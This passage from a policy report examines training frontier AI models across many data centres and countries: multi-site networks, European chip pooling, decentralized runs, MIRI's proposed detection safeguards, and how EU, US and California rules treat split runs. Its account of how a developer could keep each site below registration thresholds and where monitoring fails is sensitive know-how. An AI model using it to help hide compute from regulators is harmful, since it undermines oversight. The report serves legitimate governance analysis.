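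A message took 21 milliseconds to get from Chicago to Ashburn and back, about twice as long as light needs for 2,000 kilometers of fiber. Cables do not run in straight lines, and the equipment along the way adds delay. If the ring in Epoch AI's design had twice the assumed delay, each exchange would take 0.24 seconds, just within the 0.25 seconds allowed. The scale is harder to check, because NVIDIA used two sites, compared with 23 in the design, and about 1/1,200 as many chips.

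Microsoft has built the closest thing to such a network. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, so the company has linked its Fairwater data center in Atlanta, designed for training frontier models, to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin. The two sites are roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and Microsoft plans to add more.

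The sites communicate over fiber that Microsoft reserves for AI. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the total as 120,000 miles, some of it new and some of it cable the company had bought years earlier. Network companies often count each strand in a cable separately. By that count, the ring in Epoch AI's design would contain about 720,000 miles of fiber, six times Microsoft's total, for a single training run.

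Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, described conventional synchronous training, which Epoch AI's design also uses. He also said nobody else had really run into the problem of training across regions, because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. That may be an overstatement. According to Transformer, Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, though it is unclear how many there were or how far apart they were.

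None of this shows that Microsoft has pretrained a frontier model across both Fairwater sites. Microsoft has not named such a model in its announcements, and the network is also used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, but Microsoft finished its first data center at the Wisconsin site only in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). A full-scale run across the two sites was therefore unlikely before June 2026. The Wisconsin site is not secret, since about 10,000 construction workers helped build it and the company's president announced its completion.

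Google has described a network on a similar scale. In April 2026, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) reported that the company could connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data center and more than a million across several. A million chips would take at least eight data centers. For NVIDIA's chips, the limits are 80,000 in one data center and 960,000 in total, which would fill twelve data centers. These figures describe the network's capacity, and Google has not reported a training run of that size.

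A link of 6 petabits per second would be extraordinary between cities, but Google already builds much faster networks inside its data centers. The network in one data center can carry up to 47 petabits per second between one half of the chips and the other, according to Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*.

Smaller companies can now rent linked sites too. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart and presents them to the customer as a single cluster. It runs over 12 strands of dark fiber, which is cable that a network company lays and its customers equip. The customer doesn't need to know how to split a training run between the sites, but the provider knows that the run uses both.

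### Europe's chips

The American plan assumes a company that can buy 3.7 million chips and lacks only a place to power them. Europe is also short of chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele compare the two regions in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. The last two columns of the table show how large a training run each total could support. These figures are based on an H100 performing 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, and on Epoch AI's assumptions that chips achieve 30 percent of their rated speed and that the run lasts 100 days.

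| Region | Early 2026 | By 2030 | Largest run, early 2026 | Largest run, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 123,000 | 3.2 million | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| United States | 1.4 million | at least 19.4 million | 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The 2030 figures include all capacity that is confirmed or that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele consider likely. If these figures are right, the United States will go from having about 11 times Europe's capacity to about 6 times, but the difference in the number of chips will grow more than twelvefold.

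The first row shows why pooling appeals to Europeans. With all 123,000 H100-equivalents working together, Europe could have matched the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in 2025, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No single European cluster could have done nearly as much. But such a run would have used every chip in the count for more than three months, and most of them were presumably needed for other work. Frontier runs have also kept growing. By 2030, a run on every European chip would be only about a third the size of the one in Epoch AI's design.

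The absolute numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of all the world's AI chips in late 2025 works out to at least 5 million H100-equivalents, which is hard to reconcile with 1.4 million in the United States a few months later. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele may have counted only larger clusters. The ratio between the regions is more reliable. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 5 percent in the EU, a ratio of 15 to 1.

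Distributed training can't close this gap. Buying the 16 million H100-equivalents that separate the two regions in 2030 would cost about $260 billion at the server prices in Epoch AI's design, excluding buildings. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele name the lack of European capital as the main cause of the continent's lag, but their plan doesn't address it. Pooling the chips that Europe will have anyway could still make a European frontier training run possible.

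### Power and politics

Pooling helps more with electricity. If Europe's chips were as efficient as those in Epoch AI's design, 3.2 million H100-equivalents would need about 3.5 gigawatts. Few utilities could promise that much power to one customer at one location, but ten sites of 350 megawatts each would be easier to supply. Each site could apply for a grid connection in a different country, so the applications would proceed in parallel instead of waiting in one national queue.

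A spread-out run can also use power more flexibly. When electricity demand peaks in one country, the data center there can take a smaller share of each batch while the others take more. Grid operators can then connect it without building extra capacity for those few hours. This works best if the regional peaks come at different times and the other sites have spare chips.

Part of the political problem is that a single giant site would bring jobs and influence to one country, while the others would have to help pay for it. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele argue that a distributed run spreads these benefits over more member states and makes it easier to bring in countries outside the EU. A distributed run could also build on the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which European countries already buy and operate supercomputers together. The Paris Peace Forum makes a similar case for middle-sized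 economies in general, which it expects could develop competitive models by pooling their computing power, staff and data.

European governments have another reason to want chips on their own soil. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licenses for using American computing power from abroad. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) describes the bill as one of several legal tools the United States could use to cut off access to frontier AI infrastructure. European data centers would reduce that risk, though their owners would still depend on American companies for most of their chips.

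Agreeing on a shared training run might be harder than agreeing on where to put the data centers. The governments would have to decide who chooses the training data, who may use the finished model, and what happens if one of them withdraws its site halfway through. A method like Decoupled DiLoCo would let the others continue training immediately, but with fewer chips. A shared run therefore needs an agreement that lasts at least as long as the training.

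### Fiber, permits and data

Many of Andersson Lipcsey and Negele's recommendations are for surveys of Europe's existing infrastructure. They want the association of European grid operators and the European Commission's energy department to look for spare grid capacity, much as Epoch AI did with its list of gas plants. They want the Commission's digital department to survey the fiber that crosses national borders. They also recommend making it easier to connect AI data centers to the main fiber routes. This is sensible on Epoch AI's figures, because laying cable costs far more than buying it, and using existing routes avoids most of the digging.

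Andersson Lipcsey and Negele propose faster and more uniform permitting procedures across member states, and a set of sites that governments would approve in advance. Uniform rules matter more for a distributed run than for a single campus. If nine of ten sites are ready and the last is still waiting for a permit, the developer can start without it, but with a tenth less computing power and perhaps without a link it had planned to use.

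Their last recommendation is that the EU clarify how its existing rules on data protection and sovereignty apply when sites in different member states train together. They suggest doing so through the Cloud and AI Development Act, which was then in preparation. The training text might never have to move, because each site can keep its own share, but the sites would constantly exchange gradients calculated from that text. If the text includes information about people, it isn't obvious whether the rules for personal data also cover the gradients, and a developer would want to know before starting a run that lasts 100 days.

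### Large sites that everyone knows about

Neither plan would hide the training from governments. Every site in Epoch AI's design would draw at least 300 megawatts, and a single federal government would have authority over all of them. Researchers told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could together supply enough computing power for a frontier model, so officials could also track those companies' chip purchases, wherever the chips ended up.

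Europe's run would cross national borders, but the governments involved would have arranged it. A country hosting a tenth of the chips would know the size of the whole run from the agreement it signed, even if its own share looked modest. The developer would also have duties under EU law.

But private developers could also use the fiber and permits that make this possible. A company could rent capacity in several member states without any agreement between their governments, and each government might know only about the part in its own territory. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend that the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the largest models, monitor trends in distributed training. The office would be better placed than any one member state to notice when several medium-sized sites were working on the same model.

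## Could many small sites add up to a frontier run?

Every site in the American and European plans would be a large data center with a known owner. A training run spread across thousands of small sites would be much harder for a government to notice. The developer would need enough chips and training methods that work at that scale. In its December 2025 study of training over the internet, Epoch AI was optimistic about the methods but doubtful about the chips.

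### The methods

Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1's approach could be scaled up 256-fold, from 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Sending 4 bits per number instead of 8, and only a quarter of the numbers, would shrink each message to an eighth of its size, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. The best amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, so the run would take about 64 times the computation. Sending data in the background, as Streaming DiLoCo does, could double the model size again and quadruple the computation.

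Results from the Covenant-72B training run have since confirmed part of this estimate, with a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1 and much harsher compression. The full version would have 160 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, every participant would need about 2,560 gigabytes of chip memory, which would take two of the servers that Covenant AI asked for.

A run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is still far below the frontier, but that figure isn't a hard limit. It is based on INTELLECT-1's connections, and anyone who can afford millions of dollars' worth of chips can afford a faster line. Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to limit decentralized training anytime soon. The efficiency lost to having many replicas is a bigger problem, but a developer can make up for it with more computation, which again depends on having enough chips.

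### Growing twentyfold a year

The largest decentralized runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or roughly 20-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. Frontier runs grew about 5-fold a year and were about 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after

t = ln 1,000 / ln 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI estimates that decentralized projects would need five and a half years, until the middle of 2031, to gather a frontier amount of computing power. It concludes that they are unlikely to do so this decade.

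Even this may be too generous, because much of the growth came from a tiny base. INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024, and Covenant AI announced a run eight times as large 16 months later. That is growth of just under fivefold a year, about the same as at the frontier, so the gap would never close at that rate.

Epoch AI also seems to have overestimated the Covenant network's speed. It put the network's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. But training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes, an average of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would make Fairwater nearly 5,000 times faster.

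### Volunteers and miners

To judge how large such networks could get, Epoch AI looked at two that have already attracted enormous amounts of hardware. Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

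Epoch AI's other comparison is Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. Mining machines can't train language models, so the comparison shows only how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them. That $30 billion would be about enough for a 1-gigawatt AI site, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Neither figure includes the extra computation needed to split the work. Epoch AI estimates that training with 10,000 replicas takes about six times as much computation as training with one. That would reduce the Folding@home figure to the equivalent of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training, close to the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, and the Bitcoin figure to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Home computers also have far too little memory to hold a full replica, so a volunteer network would probably have to divide the model among its members, as Pluralis does.

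Epoch AI used the two comparisons to estimate that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Reaching the upper end would require a currency as successful as Bitcoin, with rewards that depend on useful training. Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor suggests that contributors could easily lose confidence in such a currency.

Large companies could get the chips more easily, but they have little reason to spread them over thousands of sites when a few data centers use them more efficiently. By December 2025, the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Folding@home at its peak would have needed more than three months to complete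 one run of that size.

### Where the frontier is now

The gap has become harder to measure since Epoch AI's study. The largest run Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was still xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But developers usually keep these figures secret, so the list may have missed larger runs.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 study behind the formula C ≈ 6ND. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

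"Most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. In a discussion of the news on the forum LessWrong, started by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's next large run. These are an outsider's guesses, but they give an idea of the range:

| Run | FLOP | Times larger than Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
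| Marin 535B, planned | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10²⁶ | below 210 |
| Claude Fable 5, Nesov's guess | 3 × 10²⁶ | 600 |
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 |
| Anthropic's next large run, Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3,100 |

虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the Marin run uses 11 NVIDIA racks of 72 chips each. If each chip uses as much power as in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, these 792 chips need only about 2 megawatts.

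Anthropic's figures narrow the estimated compute gap between small networks and the frontier. If a leading model takes only 10²⁶ FLOP, it needs about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, rather than 1,000 times. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

But he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A network that matched the size of Anthropic's runs without using Anthropic's methods would produce a much weaker model.

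### A 1-gigawatt run in pieces

For a developer that can buy its own chips, the important question is how small the sites could be. Suppose it could train a model in 100 days at one site drawing 1 gigawatt, and wants an equally good model, equally fast, from M sites with one replica each. Using Epoch AI's estimate that M replicas need M^0.195 times the computation,

total power = 1 GW × M^0.195

power per site = 1 GW × M^0.195 / M = 1 GW / M^0.805

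so ten times as many sites makes each one about 6.4 times smaller. The table also gives the number of chips, assuming a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on H100-equivalents at 30 percent of their rated 8-bit speed, and the cost at $30 billion per gigawatt:

| Sites | Power per site | Total power | H100-equivalents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 MW | 1 GW | 580,000 | $30 billion |
| 10 | 157 MW | 1.6 GW | 910,000 | $47 billion |
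| 100 | 25 MW | 2.5 GW | 1.4 million | $74 billion |
| 1,000 | 3.8 MW | 3.8 GW | 2.2 million | $115 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.6 MW | 6.0 GW | 3.5 million | $181 billion |

If a run were split across 100 sites, each would use as much electricity as about 20,000 households. With 10,000 sites, each would use only as much as about 500 households, which would not stand out in a city or an industrial area, but the developer would need six times the chips and power.

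The calculation assumes that every site has equally efficient chips, holds the whole model and never waits for the others. It also applies a multiplier based on up to eight replicas to 10,000 replicas. The multiplier held up at 96 replicas with the best optimizers, but if the penalty were as large as in the AdamW test with 64 replicas, each of 64 sites would draw 125 megawatts, compared with 35 under the formula. The sites could be smaller if the penalty is lower for larger models, as some experiments suggest.

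The developer could also use less power by training for longer, but there is a limit to how long is worthwhile. Rahman uses a formula based on the idea that a long run will eventually lose to one that starts later, with better chips, better methods and more money:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three values of g are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If those factors are 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the values of g are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, and T is about four and a half months. If regulation slowed progress, longer runs would make more sense, but investigators would also have more time to find them.

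### What would stay visible

A run over 10,000 sites would take 3.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than a fifth of the roughly 15.7 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025, and nearly 12 times as many as the largest data center had.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Other companies use most of the rest, so a developer would have to outbid them for chips or wait until the chips are idle.

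The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. About 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the 2025 stock was divided the same way, the rest of the world had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, fewer than the 10,000-site run would need. Anyone who wanted to train a model of this size with only a modest share of the chips in each country would first have to buy many more chips for countries outside the United States and China.

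Purchases on that scale leave records with chip makers, banks and customs offices. Rahman considers such spending by private companies in market economies easy to detect. He compares it to structuring bank deposits, which investigators have long experience of detecting.

Electricity use would be weaker evidence of AI training at a small site than at a large data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready for use, but only for coarse detection. Electricity use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for such monitoring. If a run were split across 1,000 sites or more, many other businesses would have electricity bills similar to each site's.

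Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and software can recognize AI training from this kind of data with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers measured that accuracy with cooperative customers, and it drops when training is spread over several providers. To link the parts of a split run, providers would have to check who their customers are and share each customer's total chip use with each other or with a regulator.

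A single organization directed each large run so far, from INTELLECT-1 to Pluralis-8B, and investigators could have identified it without finding any of the contributors. A developer building a frontier model would also need experienced researchers, whose colleagues would notice if they left for work they could not discuss.

### The safeguards in MIRI's study

Rahman did his study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it is safe. He concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed existing and proposed training limits by combining sites that each fall below every proposed registration threshold. He also finds that the cost of doing so rises steeply with the size of the run.

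The result depends on long extrapolations. The experiments behind the simulation had at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters, and Rahman applies their results to up to 250 times more replicas. He considers the general conclusion solid but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The simulation also assumes plenty of new text, which favors the developer.

He then rates possible safeguards by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and how much they would burden everyone else. These are the four he recommends:

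| Safeguard | Against private groups | Against states | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration threshold for memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tried these safeguards against a real run of this kind. Rahman advises against limiting internet speeds because it would burden the whole population, and against monitoring internet traffic because he expects it to achieve very little.

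**Chip registries.** Owners would report to a registry when they acquire, sell or scrap an AI chip. A registry works especially well against a split run because splitting takes more chips. It would be more reliable if the chips' locations could be verified. In one proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer correctly and times the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light does in fiber, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. It would also be a warning sign if many chips stopped replying.

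Existing chips don't have this feature, and manufacturers can add it later only to chips with suitable firmware. New capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, chips sold before a rule took effect would make up only 16 percent of it two years later. Even so, the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that existed in late 2025 would be enough for 27 of the 1-gigawatt runs in the example.

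More ambitious designs would have each chip count its own operations, so that a regulator could add up the operations in a training run wherever it took place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop this, and another 4 years before enough chips have it. Current NVIDIA chips contain counters, but these are meant for finding faults and have little protection against tampering.

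Smuggling is the other weakness. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At the server prices in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, that sum would buy about 185,000 H100-equivalents, almost a third of what the 1-gigawatt run needs at a single site. Researchers could spot the trade in public statistics, but only after the chips had shipped. A state might also make its own chips and leave them out of the registry, which is why Rahman rates registries as less effective against states.

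**Whistleblowers.** Thousands of sites need many people to install and repair the machines, and any of them might talk. If each of n people has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the run, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 10 percent for 10 people, 63 percent for 100 and more than 99.99 percent for 1,000. This is optimistic, because a technician who installs a server may not know what it will be used for. A reward would give people a reason to find out.

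Rahman would reward and protect informants who report unauthorized training, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial crimes. The commission's program pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would do something similar for illegal chip exports. Rahman's proposal requires no new hardware, so it could begin right away. But an American program can do little for an engineer working on a foreign government's secret project, and Rahman gives the proposal a low rating against states.

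MIRI's original proposal would have required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. It set no threshold for memory, which limits how large a model a site can hold. In April 2026 MIRI added a threshold of 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, an unregistered site could then hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters.

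MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) states that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. Rahman's full study, published a month later, puts the cost increase lower, at about 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The main benefit may come from the additional sites, which would require more purchases and staff that the other safeguards could detect.

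Rahman expects little inconvenience for ordinary users because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. That standard is already becoming outdated. A server with eight B200s has about 1,440 gigabytes, so every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register. As chips gain memory, a fixed threshold will cover more ordinary businesses. If regulators raise it to spare them, sites below the new threshold will be able to train larger models without registering.

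**Inspections.** Inspectors would visit a suspicious site at short notice. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022, so there is a precedent even between rivals. But at 18 visits a year, inspecting 10,000 sites would take more than 500 years, so inspectors would need leads from a registry, a bank or an informant.

Finding one site could be enough to reveal the rest, since its machines have to exchange updates with machines at the others. Inspectors would then have to act on many sites at once, because methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let a run continue after it loses some of them. A state could also refuse entry. MIRI's proposed agreement would give the United States and China the right to order inspections, but that would not help much if one of them were the suspect.

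### More sites, more evidence?

Many people who worry about training runs split across many sites assume that governments couldn't detect them. Governments can find a gigawatt data center from satellite images or grid records, but they can't find a half-megawatt one that way. Epoch AI draws a milder conclusion, that decentralized projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centers.

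MIRI, by contrast, thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a training run spread across many small sites secret. It argues that a developer that avoids using one conspicuous building has to buy more chips, rent more premises and hire more people, and that each of these is another chance for something to go wrong.

MIRI's argument is the stronger one in the case of a private developer trying to match a 1-gigawatt run, who would have to keep a project costing more than $100 billion secret across a thousand sites. But the argument depends on institutions that don't exist yet, because it assumes governments have located most of the world's chips, banned large training runs and promised to protect informants. Today, most of the evidence of such a project would be scattered among companies and countries that have no duty to compare it, and much of the activity it revealed would be legal.

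The argument is weaker against a state, which can order its staff to keep quiet and can block inspections on its territory. A state could hide a run from its own population without using thousands of sites. It would need them only to hide the run from foreign satellites and intelligence agencies, and those agencies would still be looking for the chips.

Better algorithms also weaken MIRI's argument, because they shrink the run needed, and a smaller run leaves less evidence. BackslashN called Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Nesov replied that that depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities turn out to need. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a thirtieth the size of the one in the example, would take about 116,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, even with the sixfold penalty for 10,000 replicas. That is 0.7 percent of the stock Epoch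 AI counted in 2025. To rule out a run of that size, a registry would have to account for more than 99 percent of the world's AI chips.

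## Whose law applies when a run crosses borders

A government needs leverage over a company to control how it trains AI. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins describe three kinds in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. The United States has authority over many leading developers. The European Union has a market that developers want to sell in. Countries with neither may still have leverage over the chips in data centers on their territory. Spreading a run over many countries mainly weakens this last kind, because each host has only a fraction of the chips.

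To compare the rules, suppose a company based in country A trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5. The company trains it for 100 days at ten equal sites, each in a different country, and then releases it worldwide. Under the assumptions in the table of European and American chips, the run needs about 58,000 H100-equivalents, or 5,800 at each site. Each site draws around 10 megawatts and performs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

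### What each rule measures

| Rule | Size of run | Size of site | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Above 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁰ operations per second | Developers and cluster owners |
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | No threshold | Whoever puts the model on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | No threshold | Developers |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | Bans frontier runs | Above 16 H100s | Member governments |

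President Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations, about a fifth of what the Covenant-72B run used. Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The order defined a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected at more than 100 Gbps and capable of 10²⁰ operations per second.

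Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. The chips in the example run would exceed it if they were all in one building. Spread across ten sites, they would reach only about 12 percent of it at each, and the definition did not allow sites to be added together. The company, if subject to US law, would still have had to report the run itself.

The order left a bigger gap for foreign customers. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who used their chips to train powerful models. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a model counted only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the single-data-center test. Under that definition, a foreign company could have rented several smaller American data centers and trained a model of any size across them without triggering a report.

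In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that dropped the words about a single data center. It instead defined a cluster as machines connected, directly or through other machines, by data center networking of more than 300 Gbps (Federal Register, 2024). The 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would probably have counted as one cluster because a 6-petabit ring connects them. Google's four regions, with 2 to 5 Gbps between them, would have remained separate, as would Core Automation's two sites. A developer using DiLoCo would therefore have escaped the new definition as easily as the old one.

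The proposal was stricter about runs because it covered American companies' foreign branches, so a company that moved its chips abroad would still have had to report. But President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the notes to the U.S. Code, before Commerce finalized the rule.

The EU AI Act's thresholds apply to the total computation used to train a model, regardless of the size of each site. The Act treats a model as general-purpose, roughly, if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language or images. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, it presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which the provider must assess and reduce. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, if a developer creates a model by averaging weights (parameters), the computation behind all of those weights counts. DiLoCo averages weights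 every few hundred steps, so the company in the example must add up the computation at all ten sites, and its total is 30 times the threshold.

Under the guidelines, developers should also estimate the total compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, without waiting for the run to finish.

These duties depend on where the company offers the model. A company has them if it sells access in the EU, or offers a free download there as part of a commercial activity, even if the company and all its chips are elsewhere. A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A company that trained at ten European sites but kept the model off the European market would apparently have none of these duties. But a model used only internally still counts as on the market if it is essential to a service for others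 or affects the rights of people in the EU.

According to the guidelines, the Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission can then demand information, test a model, order its recall and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it relies on the developer's own count of training compute, which may be off by 30 percent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no government had an independent way to check these counts.

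**California's SB 53**, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). It covers whoever "trained or initiated the training" of such a model (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). That definition doesn't depend on where the chips are. The developer must publish a report on the model before or when it makes the model available to others, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. The company in the example qualifies as a developer, but California could enforce the law much more easily if the company had offices, staff or customers in the state.

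**The proposed agreement.** Scher and others drafted MIRI's agreement in 2025. Unlike the three laws, it would both ban runs of this size and regulate small sites. Each site in the example has about 360 times the computing power at which an owner would have to register, so a member country would know about the site even if country A had stayed outside the agreement. To keep every site below the registration threshold, the company would need at least 3,600 sites. Alternatively, the company could use sites only in countries that had not joined, if it could get enough chips there.

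Under the two laws now in force, the nine other host countries gain no authority from each hosting a tenth of the run. They could pass their own laws, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a state has trouble enforcing its law on computing infrastructure abroad and that other states may contest the attempt. A host country can close its own site but has little power over the other nine sites or the company.

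There may also be few host countries to choose from. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that the six largest cloud providers offered H100s only in the United States and the Netherlands, and the older A100 in 17 countries and territories. Those figures are three years old and leave out private data centers, but they suggest that a company renting chips in ten countries would soon be dealing with governments that have close ties to the United States or China.

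### If no company runs it

Suppose strangers train a model together over an open network, with no company directing them. The AI Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a collaborative or consortium has a model developed by different people or organizations, the provider is usually its coordinator but may sometimes be the group itself. The Commission would decide case by case.

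This would cover any of the open runs so far. Covenant AI was clearly the coordinator of Covenant-72B, which at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP was large enough to count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act. A run about 21 times larger would also have triggered the Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Publishing the parameters under a free license would not have removed those duties, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't apply to such models.

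If a run had no coordinator, the Commission would have to find another party to treat as the provider. According to the guidelines, the website that hosts the download is not the provider. Another company that builds the model into a European product becomes the provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, but the guidelines have no equivalent rule for a developer nobody can identify. A company that retrains the model can also become a provider, but only if the retraining uses more than about a third of the original computation, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure.

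It is also unclear whether such a network would be engaged in commercial activity. One that pays contributors in tokens and charges for access probably would be, but a volunteer project like Folding@home that gave its model away might not be.

American definitions leave similar doubts. Commerce's 2024 proposal defined a company to include "any other organized group of persons", and its reporting duty also extended to individual Americans. But the duty applied to people "conducting" a run above 10²⁶ operations, and someone who supplies one server out of a thousand may not count as conducting the run. SB 53 might work better here because it covers a person who initiates the training, and somebody has to do that, even if they leave the project the next day.

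Of the four rules, only the registration rule in MIRI's proposal can apply without an organizer. Each participant in Covenant-72B had enough chip memory to fall under the revised version of that rule, but the people who joined Pluralis-8B with a single gaming card had far too little. None of the four rules would cover a network with no organizer and only small machines, though nobody has trained a model near the frontier on such a network.

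### Compute structuring

A company can split a run to stay within the law or to break it without anyone noticing. Under Executive Order 14110, ten medium-sized sites were exempt from reporting as a cluster. The EU and California rules are based on a run's total compute, however many sites share the work, so a developer that reported only part of that total would be breaking the law. Kryś and colleagues are mainly concerned with how easily a developer could hide the total.

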